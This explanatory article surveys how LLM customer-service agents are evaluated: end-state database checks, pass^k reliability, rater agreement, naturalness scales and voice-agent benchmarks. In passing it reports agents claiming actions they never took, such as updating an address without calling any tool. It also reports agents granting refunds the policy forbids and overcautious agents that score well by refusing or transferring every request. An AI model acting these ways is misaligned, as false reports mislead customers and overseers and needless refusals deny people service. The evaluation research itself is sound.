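# Evaluating task success and naturalness in LLM customer-service agents: rating scales, turn counts and what they reveal

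## What is scored in a customer-service conversation

An LLM customer-service agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to answer a company's customers. It can also act on their accounts, for example by looking up an order, canceling a flight or paying a refund. Early telephone systems that gave out train times followed a plan a designer had written in advance, and they could not help callers whose problem was missing from the plan. An LLM agent composes each reply during the conversation, so it can handle requests nobody foresaw, though it can also mishandle them in unexpected ways.

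To compare customer-service agents, companies and researchers put each one through whole conversations and score whether it solved the customer's problem, how natural the exchange was, and how many turns it took. A turn is one uninterrupted contribution by one party. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists nearly the same criteria for a support conversation: a resolved ticket, fewer than ten turns and an appropriate tone. In *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations*, a survey of nearly 250 sources, Guan, Xiong and colleagues (2025) add the agent's memory, planning and use of tools. These are mostly means to an end, and a customer notices them only through their effect on the first three measures.

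### The agent and its test

Besides the language model, such an agent needs a policy, a set of tools and a database, though the customer sees only the messages. The policy sets out the company's rules in ordinary prose. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) gives the example of an airline rule that lets a customer change the details of the passengers on a booking but not the number of passengers. Tools are functions that the model can call during a conversation, for example to fetch an order or open a return. The database holds the records that these functions read and change.

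The policy is written in prose, while the tools are code that may not enforce it. If a refund tool accepts any card on the customer's account, for example, only the model's handling of the written rules can prevent a refund that the company forbids.

A test conversation needs a scenario, a customer, the agent and a scorer. The scenario is a written test case, which Koren and colleagues break down into the customer's request, the behaviour the agent should show, and the state of the database at the start. In one of their samples, a customer asks to change a reservation, asks about travel insurance, then decides to cancel and asks about the refund. The agent should ask for the customer's ID, explain that insurance is not available during a change, ask why the customer is cancelling, and promise the refund to the original payment method.

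Test designers write some scenarios by hand and have language models generate others. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) started from about 350,000 transcripts of real calls. They had an LLM extract the steps that human staff took in each call, grouped similar sequences, and turned the groups into written procedures and then into scenarios.

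The customer may be a real one with a real problem on a live service, a person playing the part that the scenario describes, or a simulated user, which is a second LLM instructed to play that part. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares role-players and simulated users directly. It takes scenarios from τ-bench, a widely used set of simulated airline and shop conversations, keeps the agent the same, and gives the simulated user's instructions to paid participants from the crowd-work site Prolific. A simulated user is cheap and never gets tired, but it adds a second source of error, since the LLM may play the customer badly. Laskar and colleagues used the same simulated user with every agent, so that no agent could gain an advantage from having a different customer. They also gave it no tools, so any tool call in a transcript must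 come from the agent.

A test also has to keep the agent away from live records, so in the same set-up an LLM stands in for the company's real tools and makes up responses that fit the scenario, with an occasional deliberate failure. The conversation ends when the agent has resolved the request, handed the customer to a worker or ruled the request out of scope, or when it reaches a maximum number of turns. Anthropic recommends running each scenario several times because an LLM's replies vary between runs.

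The scorer may be a program, an LLM judge (a language model given a written scale and instructions to apply it), a human reader, or the customer. Anthropic separates the transcript, the record of everything that happened in the attempt, from the outcome, the state of the company's records at the end. The score depends heavily on which of these the scorer checks, because an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation.

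### One refund, scored three ways

Suppose a household goods shop has these rules. The agent must match an email address with an order number before it discusses an order. Customers may return an item within 30 days. Refunds go only to the card that paid for the order or to store credit, so that a thief who gets into an account can't collect the money on their own card. Before the agent changes any record, it must list the details and get the customer's approval.

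A customer, Ines, has ordered a lamp for $40 and a kettle for $65 and paid for both with a credit card. Her account also lists a debit card. Whoever plays Ines has instructions to return the kettle, keep the lamp and ask for the refund on the debit card. If the agent refuses, Ines objects once and then accepts a refund to the credit card. The correct final database contains one open return, for the kettle, with $65 due to the credit card, and the lamp's record is unchanged.

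Agent A handles this in eight turns. Ines writes that the kettle from last week's order is too small and has to go back. The agent says that's a pity and asks for the email address and order number, which Ines gives in the third turn. The agent looks up the order with a tool call. In the fourth turn, it says the kettle is well within the 30-day return period and asks whether Ines wants to return only the kettle, with $65 refunded to the credit card. In the fifth, Ines confirms the kettle but asks for the refund to go to the debit card, because Ines rarely uses the credit card. The agent answers "No problem at all" in the sixth turn, repeats the details with the debit card included, and asks for confirmation, which Ines gives. The agent opens the return with another tool call. In the eighth turn, it promises to email a postage label and says it hopes the lamp is working well.

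An end-state check automatically compares the database after the conversation with the correct final state. Here it finds one wrong entry, the card, so task success is 0. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, a public test from a company that deploys customer-service agents, scores its banking scenarios the same way, by whether the database changes are right, regardless of how polished the conversation is. *clem:todd* (2025), a framework for testing dialogue systems, rates naturalness from 1, for a speaker who keeps repeating the same thing, to 5, for one that a reader cannot tell from a person. Agent A could fairly get a 5. The turn count is 8 if each message is a turn, or 4 if each exchange (a customer's message and its reply) is a turn, so a reported turn count is of little use without a definition of "turn".

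Ines is delighted, and agent A would count as successful under some definitions. In *clem:todd*, raters answer yes or no to whether the conversation fulfils all of the customer's intentions. Agent A fulfilled them all, including the one the policy forbids. Anthropic's sample refund test checks the database for a ticket with the status "resolved" and a refund with the status "processed", and agent A would pass both checks. An automatic check covers only what its author thought to list. By the stricter definition the company needs, a request must be resolved as the policy allows, so agent A failed.

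Agent B gets the same scenario, and the first five turns are the same except that the agent's wording is stiffer. In the sixth turn it states the rule about refunds. Ines objects that it is the same person's money either way. Agent B repeats the rule word for word, lists the details and asks whether the credit card will do. Ines gives in, and the agent confirms the return in the tenth turn. The database is correct, but the agent scores 2 for naturalness because of the repetition and form-letter vocabulary.

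| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Task success (end-state check) | 0 | 1 |
| Naturalness (1 to 5) | 5 | 2 |
| Turns | 8 | 10 |

Agent A scores better on two of the three measures. Its mistake saved two turns, because refusing a request takes longer than granting it.

Anthropic describes two ways to combine scores into a single result. Either every scorer must pass, or a weighted total must reach a threshold. If a pass requires a correct database, a naturalness score of at least 4 and no more than ten turns, both agents fail. If the result is instead a weighted total, with naturalness counting for 50%, task success for 30% and the turn limit for 20%, and a naturalness score of 5 is converted to 1 and a 2 to 0.25, agent A gets 0.70 and agent B about 0.63, so agent A wins despite breaking the rules. Swapping the weights of naturalness and task success makes agent B win by 0.78 to 0.50.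 The conversations alone can't settle which weights are right, because that depends on what a misdirected refund costs the shop.

### Binary and ordinal scores

Those totals took something for granted, namely that a 2 lies exactly a quarter of the way from 1 to 5.

A binary score is either 0 or 1, so its average is the proportion of successes. An average of 0.7 over 100 conversations means 70 succeeded. An ordinal scale has options in a definite order, but the distances between them are unknown. On the naturalness scale above, a speaker moves from 2 to 3 by no longer repeating itself and having enough words to communicate well, and from 4 to 5 by no longer including a few slightly odd details. There is no reason to assume that these steps are the same size, so a rater is only putting conversations in order.

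Averaging ratings treats the points on the scale as equally spaced, and this assumption can change which agent scores higher. Suppose that four readers each rate two agents. The first agent gets 3, 3, 3 and 3, an average of 3. The second gets 2, 2, 5 and 5, an average of 3.5. But the step from 2 to 3 may be larger than the steps above it. If the five points are worth 1, 2, 4, 4.5 and 5, which keeps them in the same order, the first agent averages 4 and the second still averages 3.5. Researchers often average ordinal ratings anyway. The ranking does not depend on the spacing if one agent's share of ratings at or above each point on the scale is at least as large as the other's, which researchers can check by counting how many conversations got each rating.

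Task success can also be rated with more than two categories. Zhou and colleagues gave participants a survey with five answers. One is for an agent that failed, one is for an agent that correctly explained that policy ruled out the request, and the other three range from partial success to exceeding expectations. By contrast, an end-state check can give a proper refusal and a completed refund the same score of 1.

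Testers also turn ordinal ratings into a binary verdict. Laskar and colleagues have an LLM judge label the outcome of each conversation and rate several qualities from 1 to 5. A conversation passes only if it reached an acceptable ending (which may be a proper transfer to a worker), the judge gave at least 4 both for following the procedure and for keeping within the rules, the agent did not claim an action it never took, and a separate rule-based program found no serious failure. This kind of cut-off does not assume that the steps between ratings are equal, but it loses information because a 1 and a 3 both count as failures.

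### Agreement between raters

A rating is worth little if a second rater would have given a different one. The obvious measure is the share of conversations on which two raters agree, but raters who say "resolved" most of the time will agree often by luck alone. Cohen's kappa (κ) removes the agreement that luck would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose that two raters each read 50 conversations and mark them as resolved or not.

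| | Rater 2: resolved | Rater 2: not resolved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: resolved | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Rater 1: not resolved | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The two raters agree on 35 + 5 = 40 of 50 conversations, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each rater says "resolved" 80% of the time. If they assigned labels at random at that rate, both would say "resolved" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of cases and "not resolved" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement below chance.

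The same 80% agreement can produce a quite different kappa. If the raters agreed on 20 resolved and 20 unresolved conversations and disagreed on the other ten, with each rater calling five of those resolved, each would say "resolved" half the time. Chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.60. This matters for customer service because a good agent resolves most of its conversations, and kappa tends to be lower when nearly everything falls into one category. Researchers often describe a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial, but no evidence supports these conventional labels.

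Unweighted kappa also ignores how far apart two ratings are. On a five-point scale, it treats a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement, just like a 1 and a 5, so researchers often use weighted kappa for ordinal scales. A high kappa doesn't mean the raters are right. For example, two people who read agent A's conversation without knowing the shop's policy would probably agree that it went very well.

### Kinds of evidence

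End-state checks need no rater, but someone must specify the correct final state in advance. Reader ratings come from people or LLM judges who read or hear a conversation they took no part in, while participant ratings come from the person who was in it, so the two can differ. Turn counts are easy to compute from transcripts but harder to interpret. Field experiments put agents in front of real customers and can track what happens afterwards, such as whether a customer returns with the same issue within a set number of days (a repeat contact). Many comparisons between agents use only a few scenarios, so they need small-sample statistics to estimate how much of a difference is due to luck.

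## Success checked against a database in simulated conversations

A tester can use an end-state check, like the one that caught agent A's mistake, to score hundreds of conversations by the same rule. The best-known test of this kind is τ-bench (short for tool, agent and user), which Sierra released in June 2024. It has 115 scenarios set in an online shop and 50 at an airline.

### One scenario from start to finish

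In one of the shop scenarios, the simulated user, played by GPT-4 in the original test, is a customer called Mei Davis. It gets a short instruction that the agent never sees. Mei lives in postal code 80217. She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions, and she should bring up both requests together. If the shop will do only one, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know what each would save. She is in debt, sad and very brief.

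The agent gets the shop's policy and 15 tools. Seven change records, for example by canceling an order or accepting a return, and the others look things up, do arithmetic or pass the customer to a human worker. Under the policy, a customer can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so Mei has to choose between a return and an exchange.

A successful conversation could go like this. Mei makes both requests, and the agent finds her account from her name and postal code. It opens the order, sees that the bottle cost $54.04, and searches the product listings for the cheapest pet bed and chair, which would save her $41.64. It explains that she can do only one of the two and gives her both amounts. Mei picks the return. The agent asks her to confirm, then calls the return tool with the order number, the bottle's item number and the credit card on the account. The simulated user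 ends the conversation by sending a stop marker.

Mei's scenario comes with an answer key that neither side of the conversation can see. It lists one change to the database, the return of the bottle to that credit card, and two pieces of text that the agent must have told the customer, "54.04" and "41.64". The program computes

reward = (database correct) × (required information given)

where each factor is 0 or 1. An agent that accepts the return at once and never looks up the furniture leaves a perfect database and still scores 0, because "41.64" appears nowhere in its messages. An agent that opens the wrong order first and then recovers loses nothing, since looking things up changes no records. The program also ignores an omission that the policy forbids. If the agent processes the return without asking Mei to confirm, the reward is 1. Sierra acknowledges this, and describes a reward of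 1 as possibly necessary but not sufficient for a successful conversation.

*τ²-Bench: Airline* (OpenRouter, 2026) describes how the databases are compared. OpenRouter, which sells access to models from many providers, runs the airline scenarios continuously to compare the models. Its program makes the correct tool calls on a fresh copy of the database and computes a hash, a short code that changes if any entry changes. It then computes the hash of the database the agent left behind, and the two codes must match. In one run, GPT-4o mini correctly downgraded five business-class bookings to economy but scored 0 because it told the customer that this saved $14,965 instead of $23,553. The search for required text is just as strict, and a reply of "$23,552.50" fails if the answer key has "23553".

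The method depends on each scenario having exactly one correct outcome. If an instruction left out the payment method, the simulated user might choose a different card in each run, and a flawless agent would sometimes fail. Sierra's researchers drafted each instruction, ran it with an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo, read the conversation and reworded the instruction until they saw no ambiguity. They then ran every shop scenario more than 40 times and examined those the agent rarely or never passed. This takes a lot of work, and requiring a single correct outcome excludes some realistic customers, such as one who would be equally happy with a voucher or a refund, unless the instruction forces a preference.

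### Passing once and passing every time

An LLM agent can pass a scenario in one run and fail it in the next, so τ-bench repeats each scenario and reports several statistics. The simplest is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over scenarios. If an agent passes *c* of *n* runs of a scenario, its estimated chance of success on that scenario is *c*/*n*.

Researchers who test code-writing models often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds. That makes sense for code, because a programmer can generate ten versions and keep whichever passes the tests. A customer who wants a refund gets one conversation. Sierra therefore introduced pass^k (read as "pass hat k"), the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. If the agent passes a scenario with probability *p*, then for that scenario

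pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k

pass^k = *p*^k

If an agent passes a scenario 80% of the time, its chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%, but its chance of passing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

Testers don't know *p* and have to estimate it from a limited number of runs. Simply raising *c*/*n* to the power *k* gives a result that is too high on average, so Sierra counts combinations:

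pass^k = average over scenarios of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass@k = 1 − average over scenarios of C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. Suppose an agent passes three of four runs and *k* is 2. Three of the six possible pairs of runs contain only passes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.5. Every pair includes at least one pass, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1. A tester needs at least *k* runs of each scenario to use these formulas.

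The averaging has to come last. Suppose agents C and D both take a ten-scenario test. Agent C passes each scenario 80% of the time, while agent D always passes eight and never passes the other two.

| | pass@1 | Average first, then fifth power | Fifth power first, then average (pass^5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 80% | 33% | 33% |
| Agent D | 80% | 33% | 80% |

Averaging pass rates across scenarios before estimating the chance of repeated success hides the differences between scenarios, and the estimate is too low whenever some scenarios are harder than others. GPT-4o passed 61.2% of runs in the τ-bench shop, which would imply about a 2% chance (0.612⁸) of passing all eight runs of a scenario. Sierra measured that chance, called pass^8, at just under 25%, so GPT-4o must have been nearly certain to pass some scenarios and nearly certain to fail others.

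If eight customers make requests drawn at random from the test, GPT-4o has about a 2% chance of satisfying all eight. If they all make the same randomly chosen request, the chance is the pass^8 figure. A company needs pass^k for returns to know whether its agent handles them dependably, but the number of complaints it can expect in a day depends only on pass@1 and the volume of requests.

### The first results

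Sierra tested 12 models in 2024. GPT-4o did best, with a pass@1 of 61.2% on the shop tasks and 35.2% on the airline tasks, an average of 48.2%. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 20.0% and 10.8%.

Sierra's researchers also read 115 of GPT-4o's shop conversations, one per scenario, and traced four of the 40 failures to mistakes in the scenario. Of the 36 that were the agent's fault, 55% involved a wrong detail in a tool call or wrong or missing information for the customer, such as picking the wrong lamp from a long list. Another 25% were wrong decisions. In one, the policy allowed only one exchange per order, but the agent exchanged the first item before asking about the second, so the customer could not exchange the second. In the remaining 19%, the agent completed only some parts of a request.

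Removing the written policy lowered GPT-4o's score in the shop by only 4.4 points, so most of its successes there came from using tools with ordinary common sense. At the airline, where baggage allowances and cancellation rights depend on fare and membership, removing the policy lowered the score by 22.4 points, to 10.8%. A high score in the shop is therefore weak evidence that an agent can follow a company's unusual rules.

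### Customers who have to do part of the work

In τ-bench, only the agent can change anything, while the customer just talks. In technical support, however, the customer usually has the faulty device. In June 2025 Sierra published τ²-bench, which adds a mobile phone company whose simulated customers have 30 tools of their own, half for reading the state of a simulated phone and half for changing it. The agent can turn on roaming for a line in the company's records, but only the customer can switch off airplane mode, and the agent has to ask them to do it.

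Sierra builds these scenarios from small parts. Each part has a function that breaks something, a function that repairs it and a function that tests for the repair. For example, one part turns on airplane mode, lists switching it off as the solution, and then tests whether the phone has service. A program combines parts into 2,285 scenarios and checks each one by running the solution. The test must fail until the last repair is in place and pass afterwards. Sierra selected 114 scenarios for the benchmark, each with two to nine faults. The score depends only on whether the phone and the account end up in the required condition, so an agent may get them there by any steps.

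The best of the four models that Sierra tested passed about half of the phone scenarios. GPT-4.1 passed 34% of them, compared with 74% of the shop scenarios and 56% of the airline scenarios. To find out why, the researchers removed the customer and gave the agent a written summary of the problem and control of all the tools, including the customer's. This raised GPT-4.1's pass rate by 18 percentage points and o4-mini's by 25. Guiding another person was therefore a large part of the difficulty, but not all of it. The advantage of working alone shrank from 30 or 40 points to under 20 as the number of required steps grew, and long repairs were hard even without a customer.

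Some scenarios also describe the customer's personality. One customer is a 41-year-old office administrator who is comfortable using a phone, and another is a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered and needs constant reassurance. Agents did better with the administrator than with the librarian. When a scenario described no personality, they did no better than with the librarian and sometimes did worse, which suggests that leaving the personality out does not make a scenario neutral.

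Tools also kept the simulated customers closer to their instructions. Annotators read a sample of conversations and found errors by the simulated customer in 16% of those about phones, 40% of those with the shop and 47% of those with the airline. Errors serious enough to make success impossible occurred in 6%, 12% and 13%, respectively.

### Scores in 2026

Sierra now maintains all of these scenarios as part of τ³-bench, released in March 2026 with corrections from Amazon, Anthropic and others. Sierra's announcement also describes a new setting, a bank whose rules the agent has to find in 698 documents. Some tools the agent needs are mentioned only in those documents. The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, passed about 25% of the banking scenarios. It passed only 40% when Sierra gave it exactly the right documents, so finding them was the smaller part of the problem.

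Scores have risen a lot since each setting first appeared. The recent banking and phone figures below come from the *τ³-Banking Benchmark* and *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. The recent airline figure comes from OpenRouter, and the recent shop figure from Sierra's own tests of GPT-5.

| Setting | First published best score | Recent best score |
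|---|---|---|
| Shop | 61.2% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 81% (GPT-5, March 2026) |
| Airline | 35.2% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 80.0% (GPT-5.1, November 2026) |
| Phone company | about 50% (2025) | 99.1% (JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2, June 2026) |
| Bank | about 25% (GPT-5.2, March 2026) | 51.3% (Qwen3.8 Max, December 2026) |

Between the two dates in each row, some scenarios changed and so did the simulated user. Changing the simulated user alone can move scores by several points. GPT-5, for example, scored 83% on the airline scenarios in Sierra's runs, while OpenRouter's best score, with a different simulated user, was 80.0%. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, reports that some scenarios are still invalid. Still, these problems are far too small to account for a rise from 35% to 80%.

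The phone scenarios no longer separate the best models. With a success rate of 99.1%, having to guide a simulated customer can lower the score by at most about a point. Some of the gain may come from training on similar material, since the scenarios and the program that generates them are public, and two of the top three models are small "Flash" versions. OpenRouter considers such training less of a problem here than in question-and-answer tests, because a model that has seen a scenario must still carry out every step correctly.

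In 2025, a full pass through the shop, airline and phone scenarios with GPT-4.1 as both agent and simulated user cost about $40, which is cheap enough to repeat. Sierra's *τ-Bench leaderboard* links entries to complete recordings of the conversations, which outsiders can read, and marks those entries as verified.

A good agent can be hard to build even when models score highly. In September 2026 Sierra published τ^τ-bench, in which a coding agent must create a customer-service agent from a business's records, existing code and a client's requirements. Simulated customers then test the result. The best combination of model and coding tool, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, produced agents that passed 23.9% of conversations, compared with 82.2% for agents written by experts.

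### Reliability as a separate measurement

pass^k mixes two things, how good an agent is and how steady it is. An agent that always fails has a pass^k of 0, although its behaviour is perfectly predictable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate the two with measures drawn from the testing of aircraft, cars and nuclear plants. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 26 airline scenarios from τ-bench whose answer keys had passed an audit. They used a second benchmark, GAIA, for general research tasks.

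Their measure of steady results is outcome consistency:

outcome consistency = average over scenarios of (2*p* − 1)²

Here *p* is the share of runs that passed. A scenario scores 1 if the agent passes or fails every run, and 0 if it passes exactly half of them. Agents C and D both have a pass@1 of 80%, but C's consistency is 0.36 and D's is 1. When there are few runs, the measure makes inconsistent agents look slightly more consistent than they are. With five runs, a scenario that the agent has a 50% chance of passing each time scores 0.2 on average instead of 0.

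Consistency was low across all the models, even with the setting that controls randomness at zero wherever the provider allowed it. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of actions in each run but in a different order. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard from the same university, covers all 50 airline scenarios, including the faulty ones. Its least accurate agent, at 21.3%, has the highest outcome consistency, 0.72, mostly because it fails so many scenarios on every run.

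Rabanser and colleagues also tested agents under changed conditions. They made tools fail in 20% of cases, renamed fields and changed date formats, and had a model rephrase each instruction in five ways. Most agents coped well with broken tools and altered formats. Rewording caused more trouble, though the effect varied by model and the newest models did modestly better. This matters in customer service, where one customer will ask to cancel a subscription and another will ask to end a plan.

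Another measure compares the agent's stated confidence after a conversation with how often it was right. Recent models do noticeably better on this measure, and a company could use the stated confidence to decide when a worker should check the agent's decision.

The researchers conclude that two years of large gains in capability produced only small gains in reliability overall. In their data, though, reliability rose moderately on the airline customer-service scenarios and hardly at all on GAIA. There were only 26 airline scenarios, and each model ran in only one agent design.

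The same study had an LLM judge check the conversations for broken rules and weight each violation at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 by severity. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The latest models broke far fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. Rabanser and colleagues left these results out of their combined reliability score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does something disastrous in the other 1%.

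### Speaking instead of typing

All the results so far come from typed conversations. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that listen and speak at the same time on the 278 shop, airline and phone scenarios. The simulated caller is a language model with a synthesized voice. In the clean condition, the caller has an American accent and never interrupts, and the only distortion is that of an ordinary phone line. The realistic condition adds varied accents, street or indoor noise, gaps in the signal, coughs, interruptions and remarks to someone else in the room. The database check is the same as before, but an LLM judge replaces the search for exact text because a price can be spoken in many ways.

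| Agent | Typed | Clean audio | Realistic audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 85% | | |
| GPT-4.1, without reasoning | 54% | | |
| xAI voice agent | | 51% | 38% |
| OpenAI voice agent | | 49% | 35% |
| Google voice agent | | 31% | 26% |

Most of the gap between the voice agents and GPT-5 already exists in clean audio, where the best voice agent is only three points behind GPT-4.1. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from the time GPT-5 can spend reasoning before it writes a reply, which a voice agent on a phone call does not have. Noise and accents lower the voice agents' scores by another 5 to 14 points.

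The researchers added the disturbances one at a time in the shop setting to see which lowered success most. Accents lowered it by 10 points on average, interruptions and similar behaviour by 7, and noise by 4. The effect of accents varied widely between companies, from 18 points for xAI's agent to only 1 for Google's. The accents came from a speech synthesizer, so the researchers treat these figures as indicative, but a helpline that works for some accents and fails for others would be a serious problem.

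Two people also annotated 91 failed conversations. Of these, 43 came from scenarios that text models passed but most voice agents failed even in clean audio, and the annotators blamed the agent for 79% of them. The other 48 came from scenarios that most voice agents passed in clean audio but failed in realistic audio, and the annotators blamed the agent for 90% of those. They attributed the remaining failures to the simulated caller. The most common problem came at the start, when the agent misheard a name or email address, even one spelled out letter by letter, and could not open the account. In one call, the agent said it had updated a shipping address but had not called any tool.

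Voice agents have improved since the tests. In May 2026 Victor Barres, who co-wrote τ-Voice, said that they had closed most of the gap with non-reasoning text models in about eight months. But they still often fail on new scenarios. *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer commercial voice systems on 144 scenarios, from insurance calls to guiding a pedestrian through a city. The best, xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, had a pass@1 of 49%. The agents that conversed best were not the best at completing tasks, and voice quality did not predict success.

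### What a score of 1 can hide

Database checks are weakest when the agent should refuse a request. In one airline scenario, a customer wants to cancel a basic economy ticket bought more than 24 hours earlier without insurance. The policy forbids this, so the correct final database is unchanged. OpenRouter recorded GPT-4o mini canceling the ticket in one run and promising a $208 refund, which scored 0. In another run, the same model explained the rule and declined, which scored 1. An agent that ignored the customer or transferred every customer to a human worker would also have scored 1. Such scenarios raise the scores of overcautious agents, so a company that wants to detect these agents should report results for refusals and completed requests separately.

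The opposite problem arises with requests that have several parts. An agent that corrects the address on three of a customer's four orders scores 0, the same as an agent that does nothing and the same as one that cancels all four. *ATOD* (Zhang, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) instead tracks each of the customer's goals as open, pending, completed, failed or abandoned. Its completion rate is the number of completed goals divided by the number completed or failed, so the agent with three correct addresses would get 75%. But a goal that cannot start because an earlier one failed counts as pending and is left out of the calculation, so an agent that fails the first step of a long chain loses credit for only that step. Zhang and colleagues have applied the measure only to finished, synthetic conversations, so how it would rank working agents is unknown.

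The reward does not account for effort, apart from a cap on conversation length. In OpenRouter's version, a conversation automatically fails after 200 steps, but one in which the customer had to repeat the same details six times can still count as a complete success. Sierra found that some models take nine times as long as others to reach similar accuracy on the banking scenarios.

The database check also leaves out tone. Ray and colleagues list naturalness, customer satisfaction and partial success among the things τ-Voice does not measure. Some testers add other conditions. τ²-bench allows a written statement about the conversation, for example that the agent diagnosed the cause of the fault, although OpenRouter's program ignores these statements.

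Success rates can fall sharply when a benchmark checks more than the final state of the database. DuplexWorld may also require particular actions, an acceptable statement from the agent or an efficient route. The leading system reached the correct final state in 78% of conversations but met every condition in only 49%. These checks still leave out the customer's opinion, and people who play the customer sometimes disagree with the database result about whether the agent helped them.

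## Rating scales applied by readers of the transcript

An end-state check can reveal that a refund went to the wrong card, but not whether the agent was clear, stiff or repetitive. To score those qualities, testers have a person or an LLM judge rate the transcript on a written scale. The scale's wording matters a great deal because researchers use "naturalness" to mean quite different things.

### What naturalness means

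Kazi, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as User-Agents for Evaluating Task-Oriented-Dialogue Systems*, wrote a five-point naturalness scale for a language model to apply to whole conversations. Chalamalasetti and colleagues reused it almost word for word in clem:todd, with GPT-4o as the judge. In shortened form, it looks like this:

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | Repeats itself constantly, or is hard to understand |
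| 2 | Repeats itself now and then, with a limited vocabulary |
| 3 | No needless repetition, enough vocabulary, easy to understand, but people rarely talk like this |
| 4 | Probably a person, though a few details seem odd |
| 5 | Could be a person or an AI; the reader can't tell |

The lower scores depend on repetition, vocabulary and intelligibility, while the upper ones depend on the reader's guess about whether the speaker is human. These criteria can conflict. A customer writing in a weak second language may be hard to follow, which means a 1, but obviously human, which means a 5. The scale also favours agents that hide that they are AI. If an agent opens by saying it is the shop's AI assistant, a reader can't sincerely give it a 4 or 5, however clear and varied its writing.

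Chalamalasetti and colleagues also have GPT-4o give six answers in one reply, covering task completion, the naturalness and coherence of both speakers, and how often the customer strays from the expected course of the conversation. GPT-4o may not explain its answers, so when it gives a 3 for naturalness, we can't tell what was wrong.

*Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026) defines naturalness without asking raters to guess about the speaker. After talking to a voice assistant for ten minutes, raters used a six-point scale to score how natural, conversational and suitably concise the exchange felt. The scale has no middle option, so every rater has to lean one way. A long, careful paragraph that a shop worker might well have written could earn a 5 in clem:todd but a poor mark from a caller who has to listen to it.

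The yes-or-no question about task completion also differs between studies. Kazi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether the agent completed every request the simulated customer made, while the judge in clem:todd decides whether the conversation fulfilled every intention in the customer's written goal. The two rules can give different results when the simulated customer forgets something. In a sample conversation from Kazi and colleagues, the goal is to book a hotel room for six people for four nights from Sunday. The simulated customer never mentions the number of people, the number of nights or the day, yet the agent announces a booking and gives a reference number. The agent could pass under Kazi and colleagues' rule because it did what the customer asked, but it should fail under clem:todd's rule, even though the customer made the omission.

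Kazi and colleagues checked their GPT-4 judge by having it and four people score task completion in the same 50 conversations. Later studies have checked more qualities this way and used better measures of agreement.

### Scores for the simulated customer

Some published naturalness scores are ratings of the simulated customer. Researchers collect them to show that their test conversations are realistic, but someone skimming the paper can easily mistake them for ratings of the agent.

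*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models keep up with a user whose requirements change. In one scenario, a beginner's inventory spreadsheet grows, request by request, into a system with barcode scanning, links to suppliers and demand forecasts. The user then asks for a schedule to build it all within a couple of months, and the correct response is to reject that timeline. Three annotators read 40 conversations and gave the simulated user average scores of 4.4 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.6 for coherence. The nine models under test passed only 43% to 60% of the 490 scenarios. They passed 87% to 96% of those that required keeping track of several constraints, but averaged about 25% when a project outgrew its limits or its original goal no longer made sense.

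The published naturalness scores in clem:todd are also for simulated customers. GPT-4o gave Qwen2.5-32B an average of 4.65 and Llama-3.3-70B an average of 4.42, so both fell between "probably a person" and "can't tell". Chalamalasetti and colleagues then showed one annotator pairs of conversations about the same task, one generated with the model as the customer and one from a collection of conversations between people. The annotator found the generated conversation more natural in 19 of 50 pairs for Qwen and 8 of 50 for Llama. Guessing would give about 25, so luck could explain Qwen's result but hardly Llama's. Llama did this poorly despite its average score of 4.42. The annotator also saw the agent's lines, which may have revealed that some of the conversations were generated.

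### High marks for unresolved requests

A scale can also cover several qualities and combine them into a total. In *ToolTurns*, Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) test assistants that look up information with tools from a large public catalogue. Each of the 2,620 problems begins with a vague request, such as when the big game is, and continues with two follow-up requests. An LLM judge rates the whole conversation on five qualities, in a separate call for each. The only possible scores are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the total is

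total = 0.30 × correctness + 0.20 × (consistency + relevance + efficiency) + 0.10 × adaptability

Consistency means that the agent's claims match the tool results. Efficiency means using few tool calls and turns, and adaptability means handling clarifications and corrections well.

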